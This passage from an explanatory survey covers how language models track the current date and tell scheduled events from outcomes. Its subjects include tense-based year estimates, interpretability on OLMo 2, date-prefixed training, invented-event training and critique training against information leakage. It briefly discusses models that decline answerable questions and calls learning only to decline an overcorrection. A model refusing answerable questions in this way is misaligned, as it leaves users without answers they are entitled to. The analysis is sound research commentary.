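| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
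| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Each edit changed its intended measure and left the other almost unchanged. The edits to the tense came within six years of all eight targets and scored between 0.00 and 0.10 against the ideal pattern, much better than any other method. The obvious next experiment is to apply both edits to one model and check whether they interfere with each other or with anything else the model has learned.

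Fine-tuning moved the tense-based year forward better than back. The researchers describe this year as falling back to about 2020 outside a narrow range of targets, but with a target of 2058 it reached 2050. The forward shift looks promising because real updates always go forward. However, the models fine-tuned for 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52 against the ideal pattern, the worst results in the comparison. Their tense changed at roughly the right year but was wrong across much of the rest of the range.

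To see why the two measures differ, the researchers looked inside the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for each piece of text. The researchers ran the model on one prompt with an early year and another with a late year, and copied a small part of those numbers from one run into the other. In layers 4 to 22, copying a single value at the point where the year ends in the prompt was enough to change the tense of the next word. Copying a randomly chosen value did not change the tense.

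The same swap worked in the early layers when the number came from a sum, such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is". So the model at first treats 1789 much the same whether or not it is a date, and the tense that follows is something like a stored fact about the number. For the stated year, the researchers found no consistent place in the model to intervene, as the layers and words that mattered changed with the wording of the question. This fits the other results, since a line in the system prompt can change the model's answer without changing what it has learned about the number 2024.

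### Past tense for future Olympics

The phrase "In 2028 there" contains a year, but news reports often name an event and leave the year out. The Stanford researchers therefore wrote 29 phrases about events from 2010 to 2028, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", and gave them to base and fine-tuned versions of two OLMo 2 models, whose training data ended in 2023. The past tense prevailed throughout, even for the Olympics of 2026 and 2028, and more strongly in the fine-tuned versions. If the models had used the date of each event, "will" and "is" should have become more likely for events after 2023.

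The phrases themselves could explain this more simply than a mistaken belief that the Games had already taken place. Writers use "During the ..., there" mostly to recount something that is over, so "was" or "were" would be a good guess even for a model that ignored the event's name. The researchers infer only that recalling facts about events is an unreliable way to measure a model's current year.

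Three of the seven phrases about events after 2023 also make poor tests. One refers to the election campaign "won by Trump", which gives away the result and is identical to the phrase for 2016. Another is about a DeepSeek model release, which nobody had scheduled in 2023. A third refers to the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles without a year, and the city also hosted them in 1932 and 1984, so the past tense is correct for two of the three Games. The other four phrases describe clearly identified events that were already expected.

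A better test would put each event in several kinds of sentence, include matched events that had certainly happened, and ask directly whether each event had taken place. If a model answers that the 2026 Winter Olympics are still to come but continues "During the Games," with "there were", the problem is a habit of wording. If it also answers that they are over and names a winner, the error is factual too. The habit alone could still lead a model to report things that haven't happened, because it produces text one piece at a time. Once it has written "During the Games, there were", it can hardly finish the sentence without describing something as past.

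The study's other test without years asked for the most recent case of something that recurs, such as the latest host city of the Summer Olympics. It covered 18 such facts, each worded three ways. The base models gave the answer that was correct in 2023 4% of the time and a real but older answer 81% of the time. Their grammar was more up to date than their recall of outcomes, perhaps because older winners and hosts appear in many more texts. Correcting the date would not by itself correct this preference for older answers.

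### Placing events before or after "now"

Models can make some use of a present date when the question directly requires it. In *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference*, Zhang and Rayz (2025) tested this with dated Wikipedia passages, replacing the names and events with codes so that the models couldn't rely on memory. They gave a model a passage, one of its events and a line such as "Current time: 1905", and asked it to rate how close the event was to the current time, from 0 to 1. They moved the current time along the timeline, producing 19,448 pairs of times and events.

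All four models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the highest ratings to events at the stated present. Ratings fell gradually for events further in the past and more steeply for events further in the future. For events more than 50 years away in either direction, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 mini gave unstable ratings and sometimes placed the events close to the present.

A stated "now" changes how these models treat events, and they treat past and future events differently. But the difference is hard to interpret because a rating of closeness has no agreed correct value. Zhang and Rayz first take it to mean that models handle the near past somewhat better than the near future. After a second version of the test, with ratings from −1 to 1 and an even sharper drop for future events, they suggest the opposite. The test also doesn't measure whether a model would report an event correctly.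 A vote due tomorrow and one held yesterday could both deserve a rating of 0.99, so a model could rate both well and still tell a user that tomorrow's vote had already happened.

### How a date selects a fact

A date can also help a model choose between facts it has learned. The footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, for example, played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines how four models of seven to eight billion parameters complete sentences such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for".

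They blocked *attention*, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier words while processing a later one. When they stopped the model from drawing on the year while it processed the name, the correct answer became less likely, an effect that appeared in the early and middle layers. Stopping it from drawing on the year while it processed the last word of the prompt, "for", had the same effect from the middle layers onwards. The year therefore reaches the answer by two routes. It affects how the model processes the name, so that the model in effect looks up Ronaldo as he was in 2010, and it also goes directly to the last word, where the model produces its answer.

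To check the route through the name, they copied the model's internal numbers for the name from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with a different year. This made the first year's answer more likely and the second year's less likely, and hardly affected the answers for other years. The effect was mostly specific to the person or organisation named. A general "2010" adjustment, estimated from other names, reproduced at most about a quarter of it.

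In all four models, the separate gains from the two routes added up to within 7% of the gain from both together. The name mattered more for questions about who held an office, while the direct route mattered more for questions about sports teams.

This explains how a year can select an answer that the model already has. Niwa and colleagues used years between 2010 and 2020 and kept only questions that a model answered correctly for at least two years with different answers. For an event after the knowledge cutoff, the model has no stored outcome to select. The texts that mention March 2026 in an older model's training data are forecasts, plans and previews, so adding that date to a question may well make the preview easier to recall, though this experiment didn't test that.

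The experiment also put the year at the start of the sentence, where it marks the period the sentence is about, whereas a date in a system prompt marks the present. Word order may matter too, because a model processing a word can use only the words before it. In "Did the council vote in March 2026?", the model therefore can't use the date when it processes "council". A date in the system prompt comes before the whole question, but whether models use it through the same mechanisms as a year at the start of the sentence is an open question.

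### Choosing between "will" and "did"

Giving a model the correct date is most useful before an event is due. If a council vote is scheduled for Friday, the date is usually enough to stop the model from reporting the vote as over before then. After Friday, the model should no longer say that the vote will happen that day, but it still needs a report of the outcome before it can say that the vote took place.

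For this reason, adding the date could reduce one kind of false occurrence and increase another. Suppose that a model has the error rates of the earlier worked example (30 of 50 cancelled events and 5 of 50 events not yet due) when its prompt contains no date. For another 10 of the cancelled events, it answers "not yet due" because it takes the present to be earlier than it is. With the correct date, it makes no more mistakes about the future, but it changes those 10 answers to "happened":

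```
reported as having happened    no date     correct date
cancelled events               30 / 50       40 / 50
events not yet due              5 / 50        0 / 50
both groups                    35 / 100      40 / 100
```

In this example, which uses invented numbers, telling the model the date improves its grasp of the present but also leads to more false reports. None of the three studies of dates measured this effect. A developer can measure it by running the same questions with and without the date.

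The prompt should give the full date, not just the year, because the year alone can't distinguish Thursday 5 March from Monday 9 March. The Stanford results for system prompts come from prompts that gave only a year, so they provide little evidence about differences of a few days.

Stating the knowledge cutoff next to the current date is also useful, as in Google's suggested lines. With a cutoff of January 2025 and a question on 9 March 2026, the model could calculate that about fourteen months of outcomes are missing from its training data. For an event due in that gap, a developer can instruct the model to search for a report of the outcome and to write "was due on 6 March" if it finds none. The instruction should also cover events due in the last few months before the cutoff, because their results may be missing too.

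## Training on dated documents

A date in the prompt can help a model choose among the things it has learned, but the model usually learned them from documents without dates. Developers can add dates to the documents during training, or control which years the training text covers. In experiments since 2021, these methods have improved models' answers about facts that change, such as which club a footballer plays for. None of the experiments measured how often a model reports a scheduled event as having happened, so we can only infer how much the methods would reduce that error.

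### More previews than reports

Suppose a training collection contains Wednesday's preview of a council vote and Saturday's report of it. The dates explain why one article puts the vote in the future and the other puts it in the past. Without them, little shows which article came later. Few sentences name a year, either. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) found in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that only 3.9% of the sentences in a large news collection mention a year from 2010 to 2018, and 2.1% mention the year of publication.

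For events long before the knowledge cutoff, this may do little harm, because people go on mentioning the outcome for years. Close to the cutoff, previews can outnumber reports, as in this example with invented numbers of articles:

```
budget vote due              previews    outcome reports
two years before cutoff         12             30
two days before cutoff          12              4
one day after cutoff            11              0
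```

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that news coverage favours events that occur. They are concerned with test questions written from news articles, but the same bias affects training text. For example, a cancelled vote may appear only in previews, even if it was due long ago.

If previews dominate near the cutoff, sentences about the last few years should lean towards the present and future tenses. The tense counts in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* allow a rough check, because OLMo 2's training text ends in December 2023. In the text from the first stage of training, the verbs used with each year shift from mostly past to mostly present and future at 2020, or at 2017 in a looser count that includes years and verbs anywhere in the same sentence. Text about a year that had long ended by the cutoff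 therefore still leaned away from the past tense.

This fits the explanation but supports it only weakly. The counts group "is" and "are" with "will", so an article written during 2020 looks the same as a preview of 2020. The first stage's text may also end earlier than the collection as a whole. In the second stage, the change comes at 2024 or 2023, about where the data end. A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would take events with known dates and count each one's previews and outcome reports in a public training collection.

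*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that recent text is scarce. It sorts a sample of about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) by the date a crawler collected each web page. Pages collected in 2017 and 2018 supplied 24.8 billion tokens, but those collected in 2023 and 2024 supplied only 9.8 billion. Because a page can't be crawled before it is written, at most a tenth of the sample was written in 2023 or 2024.

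### What a stated cutoff leaves out

A developer's published cutoff is usually the date of the newest training data. *Dated Data* contrasts this with the *effective cutoff*, the date of the version of a source that most closely matches what a model learned. To estimate it for Wikipedia, the researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's *perplexity* on them. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text easily, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the estimated effective cutoff.

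The RedPajama models had a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in their training data, but their effective cutoff was in mid-2019. *Dated Data* attributes the gap to old copies of pages in the training data. More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in that data were versions from before 2023, because new web crawls contain many old pages. Deduplication software also misses copies with small differences, such as extra spaces. A mid-2019 page about the Tokyo Olympics describes the Games as due in July 2020. A model trained on many such copies and one later version may reproduce the original plan more readily than what happened.

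Only models trained on the Pile had an effective cutoff close to the stated one. The makers of that collection deliberately included the March 2020 version of Wikipedia three times. When developers removed the repeats, the effective cutoff moved earlier. Developers could perhaps give outcome reports more weight by repeating them.

Different measures can give very different cutoffs for the same model. For the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the Wikipedia method gives October 2018 and the tense-based method gives 2023. In the Stanford researchers' comparison of 13 models, the Wikipedia method missed the end of the training data by 2.71 years on average, about three times the error of the tense-based method. For a user asking about an event, though, the Wikipedia method's older date may better indicate what the model will recall.

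A model may also know about some events after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, whose documented cutoff was October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When they added a system prompt stating that its cutoff was November 2023, it mentioned a "planned meeting" and continued, "They met on November 15, 2023". The two presidents did meet that day, and the meeting was not announced until 8 November.

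Paleka and colleagues suspect that the model had data from after October, but they can't confirm it. The press was already discussing a visit in October, and the model could have guessed the date. If it did guess, it knew only previews, and "They met" was an unsupported occurrence that turned out to be true. The question also assumed that a meeting had taken place, which makes such a guess more likely. The first answer was close to a false denial, so changing the cutoff in the prompt may have replaced one error with the other.

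Some stated cutoffs cover only pretraining, although developers may fine-tune on newer data, and some developers publish no cutoff at all. Paleka and colleagues suggest allowing a margin of a few months. A model's parameters cannot contain information from after its release date, but a system prompt can add later news.

### A date before each document

The table compares the main ways of using dates in training. The last column shows what researchers tested.

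| Method | Training input | Objective | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date prefix | News sentences, each with its year in front | Fill in a missing name or date | Changing facts and news sentences |
| Tuning to a year | Questions with the answers correct in that year | Give those answers | Changing facts |
| Training in order of time | New articles, often mixed with old ones | Continue the original training | Changing facts and news |
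| Time-limited training | Web pages from one period | Predict the next token | Changing facts |
| Parallel Universes | Articles on invented events, then pairs of answers | Predict the text, then favour the better answer | Invented events described as having happened |

The idea of a date prefix goes back to Dhingra and colleagues, who trained a 770-million-parameter model on news from 2010 to 2018 with a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each sentence. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same news without the labels. They scored both models' answers by F1, which here measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

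On facts from 2010 to 2018, the dated model scored 29.6 and the undated one 28.1. On facts from 2019 and 2020, years neither was trained on, the dated model scored 22.2 and the undated one 19.8. The undated model often gave the most famous answer from any year. For the head of the British government in 2011, it named Theresa May, while the dated model correctly named David Cameron. Neither model could predict a fact that changed after 2018, so in the later years the dates helped only with answers that were still correct.

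The prefix adds just a few tokens per sentence, but every document needs a reliable date. The benefit also depended on model size, as a 110-million-parameter model gained nothing on these facts while an 11-billion-parameter model gained about two points.

When Dhingra and colleagues moved the year in the prompt from 2019 towards 2029, the dated model's confidence in its answer from 2018 fell faster for facts that had changed before. A similar drop in confidence would be useful for scheduled events, some of which are postponed or cancelled. However, a question about a changing fact, such as who leads a government, has a correct answer for every year. The experiment included no questions without an answer, such as who won a match that was cancelled.

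A year is also too coarse a label for articles about the council's vote, since Wednesday's preview and Saturday's report would both begin with "year: 2026". Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that articles also discuss scheduled events. A full date would separate the two articles, but training of this kind teaches a model to write what a document of the given date would probably contain. On Monday 9 March, most articles that mention the previous Friday's vote will describe it as over. A model given that date might therefore write "voted" without having seen a report that the vote took place.

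### Tuning a model to a chosen year

A developer can also fine-tune a pretrained model to prefer the answers of a chosen year. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ended in September 2022, but its answers best matched those of 2019.

Researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of the model on 5,000 questions paired with the answers for 2022. The prompts contained no date, so the model had to learn a general preference for recent answers. On new questions, its F1 for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.9. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five worked examples to the prompt gave an F1 of 27.4 without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had a clearer advantage for 2021, scoring 29.2 against 25.9 for prompting.

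The fine-tuned model scored 55.4 when Zhao and colleagues accepted answers that were correct in any year, so many of its answers were still out of date. Tuning worked best for 2019, and worse for 2022 and 2023 than for 2010 or 2015. The researchers think the training text contains too little about recent facts, though they didn't examine it.

Their choice of training questions matters for scheduled events. They sampled ten of the model's answers to each question and kept the questions on which it already came closest to the correct answer. They wanted to bring out knowledge the model already had, because training it to give answers it doesn't know can encourage it to make things up. Similarly, if the model has seen only previews of an election held just before the cutoff, fine-tuning it to name the winner would reward guessing.

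Zhao and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which trains the model to give the latest answer it seems to have learned for each question and to state that answer's year first. This version scored lower for 2022 (25.7) but higher when answers from any year counted (57.9). If an answer is labeled as being from 2021, the user at least knows it may be out of date. All these tests used changing facts, so they don't show that a model can tell a preview from a result, and year-shifted fine-tuning has the same limit.

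### Training in order of time

In StreamingQA, monthly updates on new articles needed far fewer steps than full retraining. Dhingra and colleagues compared models trained with and without date prefixes on news from 2010 to 2018, then continued training them on a mixture of that news and articles from 2019. The model without date prefixes improved on 2019 but forgot some older facts. The dated model forgot very little as long as new articles made up no more than 60% of the mixture. After 10,000 extra steps on an even mixture, it performed as well as a model retrained for 300,000 steps.

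This saving is the best-supported benefit of dating documents. Training in date order might also help with scheduled events, since a model would see the outcome report after the previews, and recent training can override older training. But each update would end with previews of events whose outcomes are reported only in the next update, so monthly training would keep moving the problem to newer events. It also wouldn't help with a cancelled event that nobody wrote about again.

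Later work has mostly had other aims. One example that Faro and colleagues list is a 2025 project that fine-tuned Llama 3 on five historical collections of ten million words each. It captured changes in the meaning and use of words, not the outcomes of events.

### Leaving out everything after a date

TiMoE goes further by excluding later text when it answers questions about earlier years. Faro and colleagues trained six models of 480 million parameters, each on web pages crawled during a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. When a question comes with a year, the system switches off the models from later periods and combines the predictions of the rest.

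Faro and colleagues tested TiMoE on 10,063 multiple-choice questions about facts that change, with wrong options taken from earlier and later years. TiMoE was about 3% more accurate than ordinary three-billion-parameter models whose prompts included the year. The researchers report up to 15% fewer errors from future knowledge, though they emphasize a drop in outdated and irrelevant answers in their discussion of the results. TiMoE averaged 49.6% on eight general tests, compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on all the text at once, a gap the researchers call the "curse of time-awareness".

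Sorting by crawl date ensures that no page is newer than its period, but it allows any amount of older text. For scheduled events, switching off later models would remove the outcome reports that could lead a model to treat a future event as past, but the previews would remain. If a question comes after the newest period, there are no later models to switch off, and the system has the same knowledge gap as any other model. Two-year periods are also far too long to separate a vote from its preview.

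### Invented events from 2030 to 2035

Real news is hard to use for testing how models learn new events, because newer models may already have been trained on it. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses invented news instead. Its 41 events, set between 2030 and 2035, include hurricanes, an economic crisis, a British general election and the 2034 football World Cup. Language models drafted the events as networks of linked facts, and two people checked them for contradictions, such as an impossible tournament bracket. They discarded and replaced about a quarter of the events and corrected 35% of the people, places and other items in the rest. The work took about 350 hours.

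The invented facts mostly add to what models have already learned instead of contradicting it. Earlier tests used changes such as moving the United Kingdom to Oceania, which conflict with thousands of other facts. Zheng and colleagues also kept the known details of real future events, such as a tournament's venue.

The training method, SYNAPSE, has two main stages. In the first, GPT-4.1 writes between 6 and 15 articles about each event, and a smaller model learns to predict their text. In the second, the smaller model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse. The worse answer may be outdated or invented, or it may decline to answer even though the articles contain the fact. For some questions about an event's consequences, the worse answer concludes that no such disaster occurred, so the training directly penalises false denials.

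The second stage uses *direct preference optimisation*, which compares each answer's probability with its probability before this stage:

```
gain(answer) = log( probability now / probability before )
loss = -log sigmoid( 0.1 x [gain(better) - gain(worse)] )
```

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. A smaller term also rewards the better answer directly. Zheng and colleagues then train the model on about as many general pairs, unrelated to the events, to protect its other abilities.

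The study inserted 542 facts from 29 events into three models and tested the models on 1,314 questions. The table gives the accuracy of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The comparison method, IKE, puts 32 retrieved facts in the prompt and doesn't change the model.

| Method | All questions | Single facts | Chains of facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt (IKE) | 64.2% | 95.5% | 44.0% | 41.4% |
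| SYNAPSE | 73.7% | 87.5% | 44.2% | 84.3% |
| SYNAPSE with 10 retrieved facts | 79.8% | 98.5% | 54.8% | 76.9% |

Most of SYNAPSE's advantage comes from questions about consequences, such as what happened to insurance prices after a storm. Methods that relied on facts in the prompt often gave no answer to these questions. SYNAPSE trains a model to give one, and general knowledge about storms can be enough to make it plausible. Retrieved text was more reliable than training for the plain facts of an event, including whether it took place.

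Generating the material for 542 facts took about 18 hours, and training took another 8 hours on two high-end graphics processors. In a smaller experiment with only the first stage, accuracy was 45% with one article about each event's outcome and 71% with six, even though the model went through each article ten times. A real event just before the cutoff may have fewer than six such articles.

### Teaching a model to decline

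Two fifths of the event-related pairs train the model to decline a question. Some of these questions are about details that no article contains, such as the temperature on the day of a disaster. The better answer gives the information the model has about the event and explains that it is not detailed enough to answer the question, while the worse answer invents a figure.

In other pairs, the question is about another invented event that appears in none of the articles. If the event is dated between 2030 and 2035, the better answer is that the model has no record of it. If it is dated 2036 or later, the better answer is that it falls after the model's cutoff of December 2035. In both cases, the worse answer confidently describes the event as if it had happened. These pairs train the model to abstain without denying the event.

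Zheng and colleagues then asked 258 new questions that the models should have declined. The table shows how often they did so.

| Model | Before training | Event pairs only | Event and general pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

The full method helped Llama slightly and Gemma more, but it made OLMo worse. After training, OLMo answered about a third of the questions it should have declined. Learning many new events can evidently make a model more likely to answer questions about events it has never seen, even when the training includes examples of declining.

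The balance between answering and declining depends heavily on how developers mix the training data. In an experiment with 150 facts, Llama answered 89.5% of the answerable questions correctly but declined only 2.9% of the unanswerable ones when event pairs and general pairs alternated at every training step. When the two kinds alternated in longer blocks, it answered 77.9% correctly and declined 82.9%. Comparing the models only on answerable questions would therefore favor the one that almost never declines the unanswerable ones.

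The study doesn't test whether a model can separate plans from outcomes, because its articles present every main event as having happened. The 2034 World Cup is a real scheduled event, and a model with this training would name a winner if asked in 2026. That is harmless in a laboratory, and Zheng and colleagues label the data as fictional, but it shows that a few articles can lead a model to state the result of an event that is still anticipated. Researchers could test the distinction in the same invented world by writing previews of every event, outcome reports for some and cancellation notices for others, and then asking the model what had happened.

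## Training on answers that separate plans from outcomes

In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (May 2026), Ding, Wu and colleagues built the distinction between plans and outcomes into the training data. They had one model criticise answers to questions set at an earlier date. They told this critic to accept a statement that an event "was scheduled, planned, announced, selected, or expected" if people could have known it by that date, and to reject a statement that the event had already happened if it happened only after that date.

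They mainly wanted models to answer as if from an earlier date, rather than to prevent false occurrences. An analyst could then, for example, test an investment strategy on past years without the model using what it knows about later share prices. The model has to ignore anything it knows from after a set date, the *imposed cutoff*, and they call any use of later information *leakage*. Here the model knows the outcome and has to leave it out, whereas a model asked about last Friday's council vote usually doesn't know the outcome and may make one up.

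### How the critiques are made

The questions come from *ExAnte*, a benchmark by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025). In one part, the model is asked for the exact date of an event that happened after a given cutoff, such as the rescue of a football team from a Thai cave in July 2018. Annotators removed events that people could have predicted, so this part is a poor source of scheduled events. In the other part, the model is asked for five facts about a Wikipedia topic as of a given date.

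Ding and colleagues turned each question into several prompts. For each event in the first part, they set the cutoff 1, 14 or 30 days before the event, worded it as a rule ("Use only information available before...") or as a scene ("Assume today is..."), and put it before or after the question, which made 12 prompts per event. Each Wikipedia question kept one cutoff, so it got four prompts. This produced 9,072 examples from the first part and 5,268 from the Wikipedia questions, and they used 80% of the examples for training.

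The critic was GPT-5.4. It received a prompt, the cutoff and a candidate answer, and wrote a short critique that ended in "Conclusion: right" or "Conclusion: wrong". Two smaller models, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, then learned to write the same critiques:

```
input    prompt + imposed cutoff + candidate answer
target   critique + conclusion
loss     -log P(target | input)
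```

The small models are not trained to write corrected answers. After training, they answer questions directly, without writing a critique. The training teaches them to judge answers, in the hope that this also changes how they answer.

Only the critic's instructions for the Wikipedia questions distinguish scheduled events from completed ones. For the date questions, any date after the cutoff is wrong, and the published critique recommends "I don't know" instead. Every cutoff for these questions falls before the event, so "I don't know" is always a safe answer.

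### The satellite launch as a training item

The satellite from the earlier example was due on 14 March 2026 and launched on 17 March. A Wikipedia-style item about it could look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Use only information available before 5 March 2026. State one fact about the satellite. |
| Faulty answer | The agency launched the satellite on 14 March 2026. |
| Critique | On 5 March, one could say that the agency had scheduled the launch for 14 March, but not that the launch had taken place. Conclusion: wrong. |
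| Corrected answer | The agency has scheduled the satellite's launch for 14 March 2026. |

The model would train on the first three rows. The last row is what it should produce later, when it gets a similar question.

If the cutoff is instead 20 March, the faulty answer is still false, but only because of the delay, so the critic needs information about the delay to reject it. For the date questions, GPT-5.4 receives the true date of the event. For the Wikipedia questions, it receives no reference text and must rely on what it learned in training. If its training data contained only previews of the launch, it could easily approve the answer. Giving it a record of the outcome, with its date and evidence, would prevent this.

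The example that Ding and colleagues publish, about the Tokyo Olympics as of 1 January 2020, has the same weakness. GPT-5.4 accepts a claim that the opening ceremony was planned for 24 July 2020, and rejects one that the torch relay "began on March 26, 2020", because in January the relay was still only a plan. The conclusion is right, but the relay did not begin on that date. The organisers postponed the Games two days before, and the relay started a year later. The faulty answer therefore contained a false occurrence, a scheduled event reported as having happened, rather than a leaked outcome. The critique gives no reason to reject the same claim with a cutoff of April 2020, when it would still be false.

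### Fewer leaks, and what counts as one

Ding and colleagues compared critique training with four kinds of prompt and with ordinary fine-tuning on valid answers written by GPT-5.4. The table shows the results for the smaller Qwen model. For the date questions, leakage is the share of answers that gave the true date. For the Wikipedia questions, leakage is the share of claims that relied on information from after the cutoff, and accuracy is the share supported by information from before it.

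| Method | Leakage, date questions (%) | Leakage, Wikipedia (%) | Accuracy, Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 76.8 | 21.8 | 61.7 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 21.8 | 26.8 | 60.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 56.0 | 22.8 | 62.4 |
| Checking its own answer | 29.5 | 22.0 | 62.8 |
| Imitating valid answers | 35.5 | 20.8 | 62.2 |
| Critique training | 0.8 | 14.0 | 66.2 |
| *GPT-5.4, plain prompt* | *22.3* | *13.3* | *81.4* |

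The paper's main result, a reduction of 41.89 percentage points, averages a 76-point drop on the date questions and an 8-point drop on the Wikipedia questions. The larger drop is weak evidence of how the model handles scheduled events, and a model could achieve it by answering "I don't know" to everything. Ding and colleagues measured only leakage on the date questions, since a correct date counts as a leak. They could have added the same questions with cutoffs after the event, where "I don't know" would be a failure. Without those, it is unclear whether the trained model learned to compare dates or only to decline. Learning only to decline would be an overcorrection, like that of Llama when one prompt about unfinished actions made it stop accepting that people who were running had run.

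The smaller drop is better evidence because accuracy rose at the same time. The 14-billion-parameter model improved more, with leakage falling from 23.3% to 11.8% and accuracy rising from 69.5% to 73.8%. Attention to dates also seems to matter. When GPT-5.4 criticised the Wikipedia answers only for factual mistakes, leakage in the smaller model rose back to 22.0% and accuracy fell to 61.8%. But no experiment removed only the rule about scheduled events, so its own contribution is unknown.

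The leak count also misses some false reports that an event happened. *ExAnte* compares each claim with two versions of the Wikipedia page, one from about the time of the cutoff and the latest one, and counts the claim as a leak if only the later version supports it. Neither version would support the claim that the torch relay began in March 2020, so it would count as inaccurate but not as a leak. False reports that postponed or cancelled events took place are therefore counted together with other inaccurate claims.

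A model can also avoid leaks by not mentioning plans. Asked for five facts about the actress Emma Watson as of 1 January 2011, the untrained model included her graduation in 2014. The trained model gave her date of birth, her age, her nationality, her best-known role and a film that was already out. None of these leaks later information, but none concerns an upcoming event either, although the last Harry Potter film was due that July. The results don't include how often the trained models correctly described a scheduled event as scheduled.

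The phrasing of the cutoff still made some difference after training. When Ding and colleagues trained the model on one phrasing and tested it on another, leakage on the Wikipedia questions was between 16% and 19%, not far below the untrained model's 22%.

### Cutoffs imposed by a prompt alone

Prompting takes far fewer resources than training, and many researchers use it to impose cutoffs. Ding and colleagues found that a rule about what information to use worked better than a scene such as "Assume today is...", and that both worked better when placed before the question than after it.

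*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tested a stricter prompt, which states that the model's memory ends on 31 December of a certain year and that it never learned anything later. Across three models, including GPT-4o, this worked for about 82.5% of questions on facts that had changed, such as who was president, and for 70% of words with new meanings. It worked for only 19.2% of questions where a later event had changed the outcome indirectly, such as the year of the Euro 2020 football tournament, which the pandemic delayed to 2021. To answer 2020, a model has to connect the delay to a pandemic it is supposed not to know about. Models trained to reason before answering did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72%, against 14% to 20% for GPT-4o.

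In June 2026, *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* added a short step to the same prompt. In one version, the model first restates its cutoff in one sentence. In another, it also recalls the relevant facts and their years in a second sentence. The table shows how often three models chose the correct answer from four options on the indirect questions, which include postponements and cancellations.

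| Model | Basic prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Restating the cutoff | Restating it, then recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 53.2% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 70.2% |

Adding one sentence to restate the cutoff helped every model. Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score, perhaps because working through a question brings up the later facts that the model has to ignore. Scores from the two studies are not comparable. With the same basic prompt, GPT-4o abandoned its usual answer on 14% of the indirect questions in the first study and 57% in the second, which used a different selection.

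The second study does not separately score events that organisers postponed or cancelled, and the answers it counts as correct are not always the ones a user needs. One question, with a cutoff of 2010, is "Which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations?" The option marked correct is Morocco, which was due to host the tournament but withdrew, and Equatorial Guinea hosted it instead. Because the question is in the past tense, a model that answers "Morocco" reports a plan as an outcome. African football's governing body chose Morocco only in January 2011, so even the plan came after the cutoff. Another question asks when YouTube's Partner Program launched. For a 2005 cutoff, the answer marked correct is "Never launched", although "not yet, as far as I know" would be accurate.

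In the same study, a model must say whether each of 900 wars, battles and other events since the 13th century ever occurred, given a cutoff zero to nine years before the event. Restating the cutoff and recalling facts raised Llama's score from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the correct answer is always "no", so a model that gave that answer regardless of the cutoff would score 100%.

Prompting a model with a cutoff date can also lead it to present later knowledge as an earlier plan. One model in the same study was given a cutoff at the end of 2020 and asked whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender. It correctly answered "No" but added that "plans were discussed". El Salvador passed the law in June 2021. The model may have drawn on a real discussion from before the cutoff, or it may have turned the known outcome into a plan. A critic that checks only for completed events would miss an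 invented plan.

An answer with low leakage can also be poor. In *ExAnte*'s test on share prices a year ahead, telling GPT-4o not to use later information cut its leakage from 87% to 7%, but the average gap between its predictions and those of human analysts grew from about $72 to $491. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same instruction cut leakage from 36% to 6% and barely changed the gap, so reducing leakage doesn't have to make predictions worse.

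### Assuming that an event will happen

Other training tasks start from the future instead of hiding it. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Time-R1*, trained a three-billion-parameter model to predict the month of a news event from a headline and a short summary. The prompt tells the model to assume that the event "definitely will occur within the next few months or years" and forbids the answer "No event". They used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Before small bonuses for correct formatting, the scores work like this:

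```
accuracy = exp(-0.1 x months of error)

correct month         1.00
three months out      0.74
twelve months out     0.30
"No event"            0, minus a penalty of 0.2 or 0.3
```

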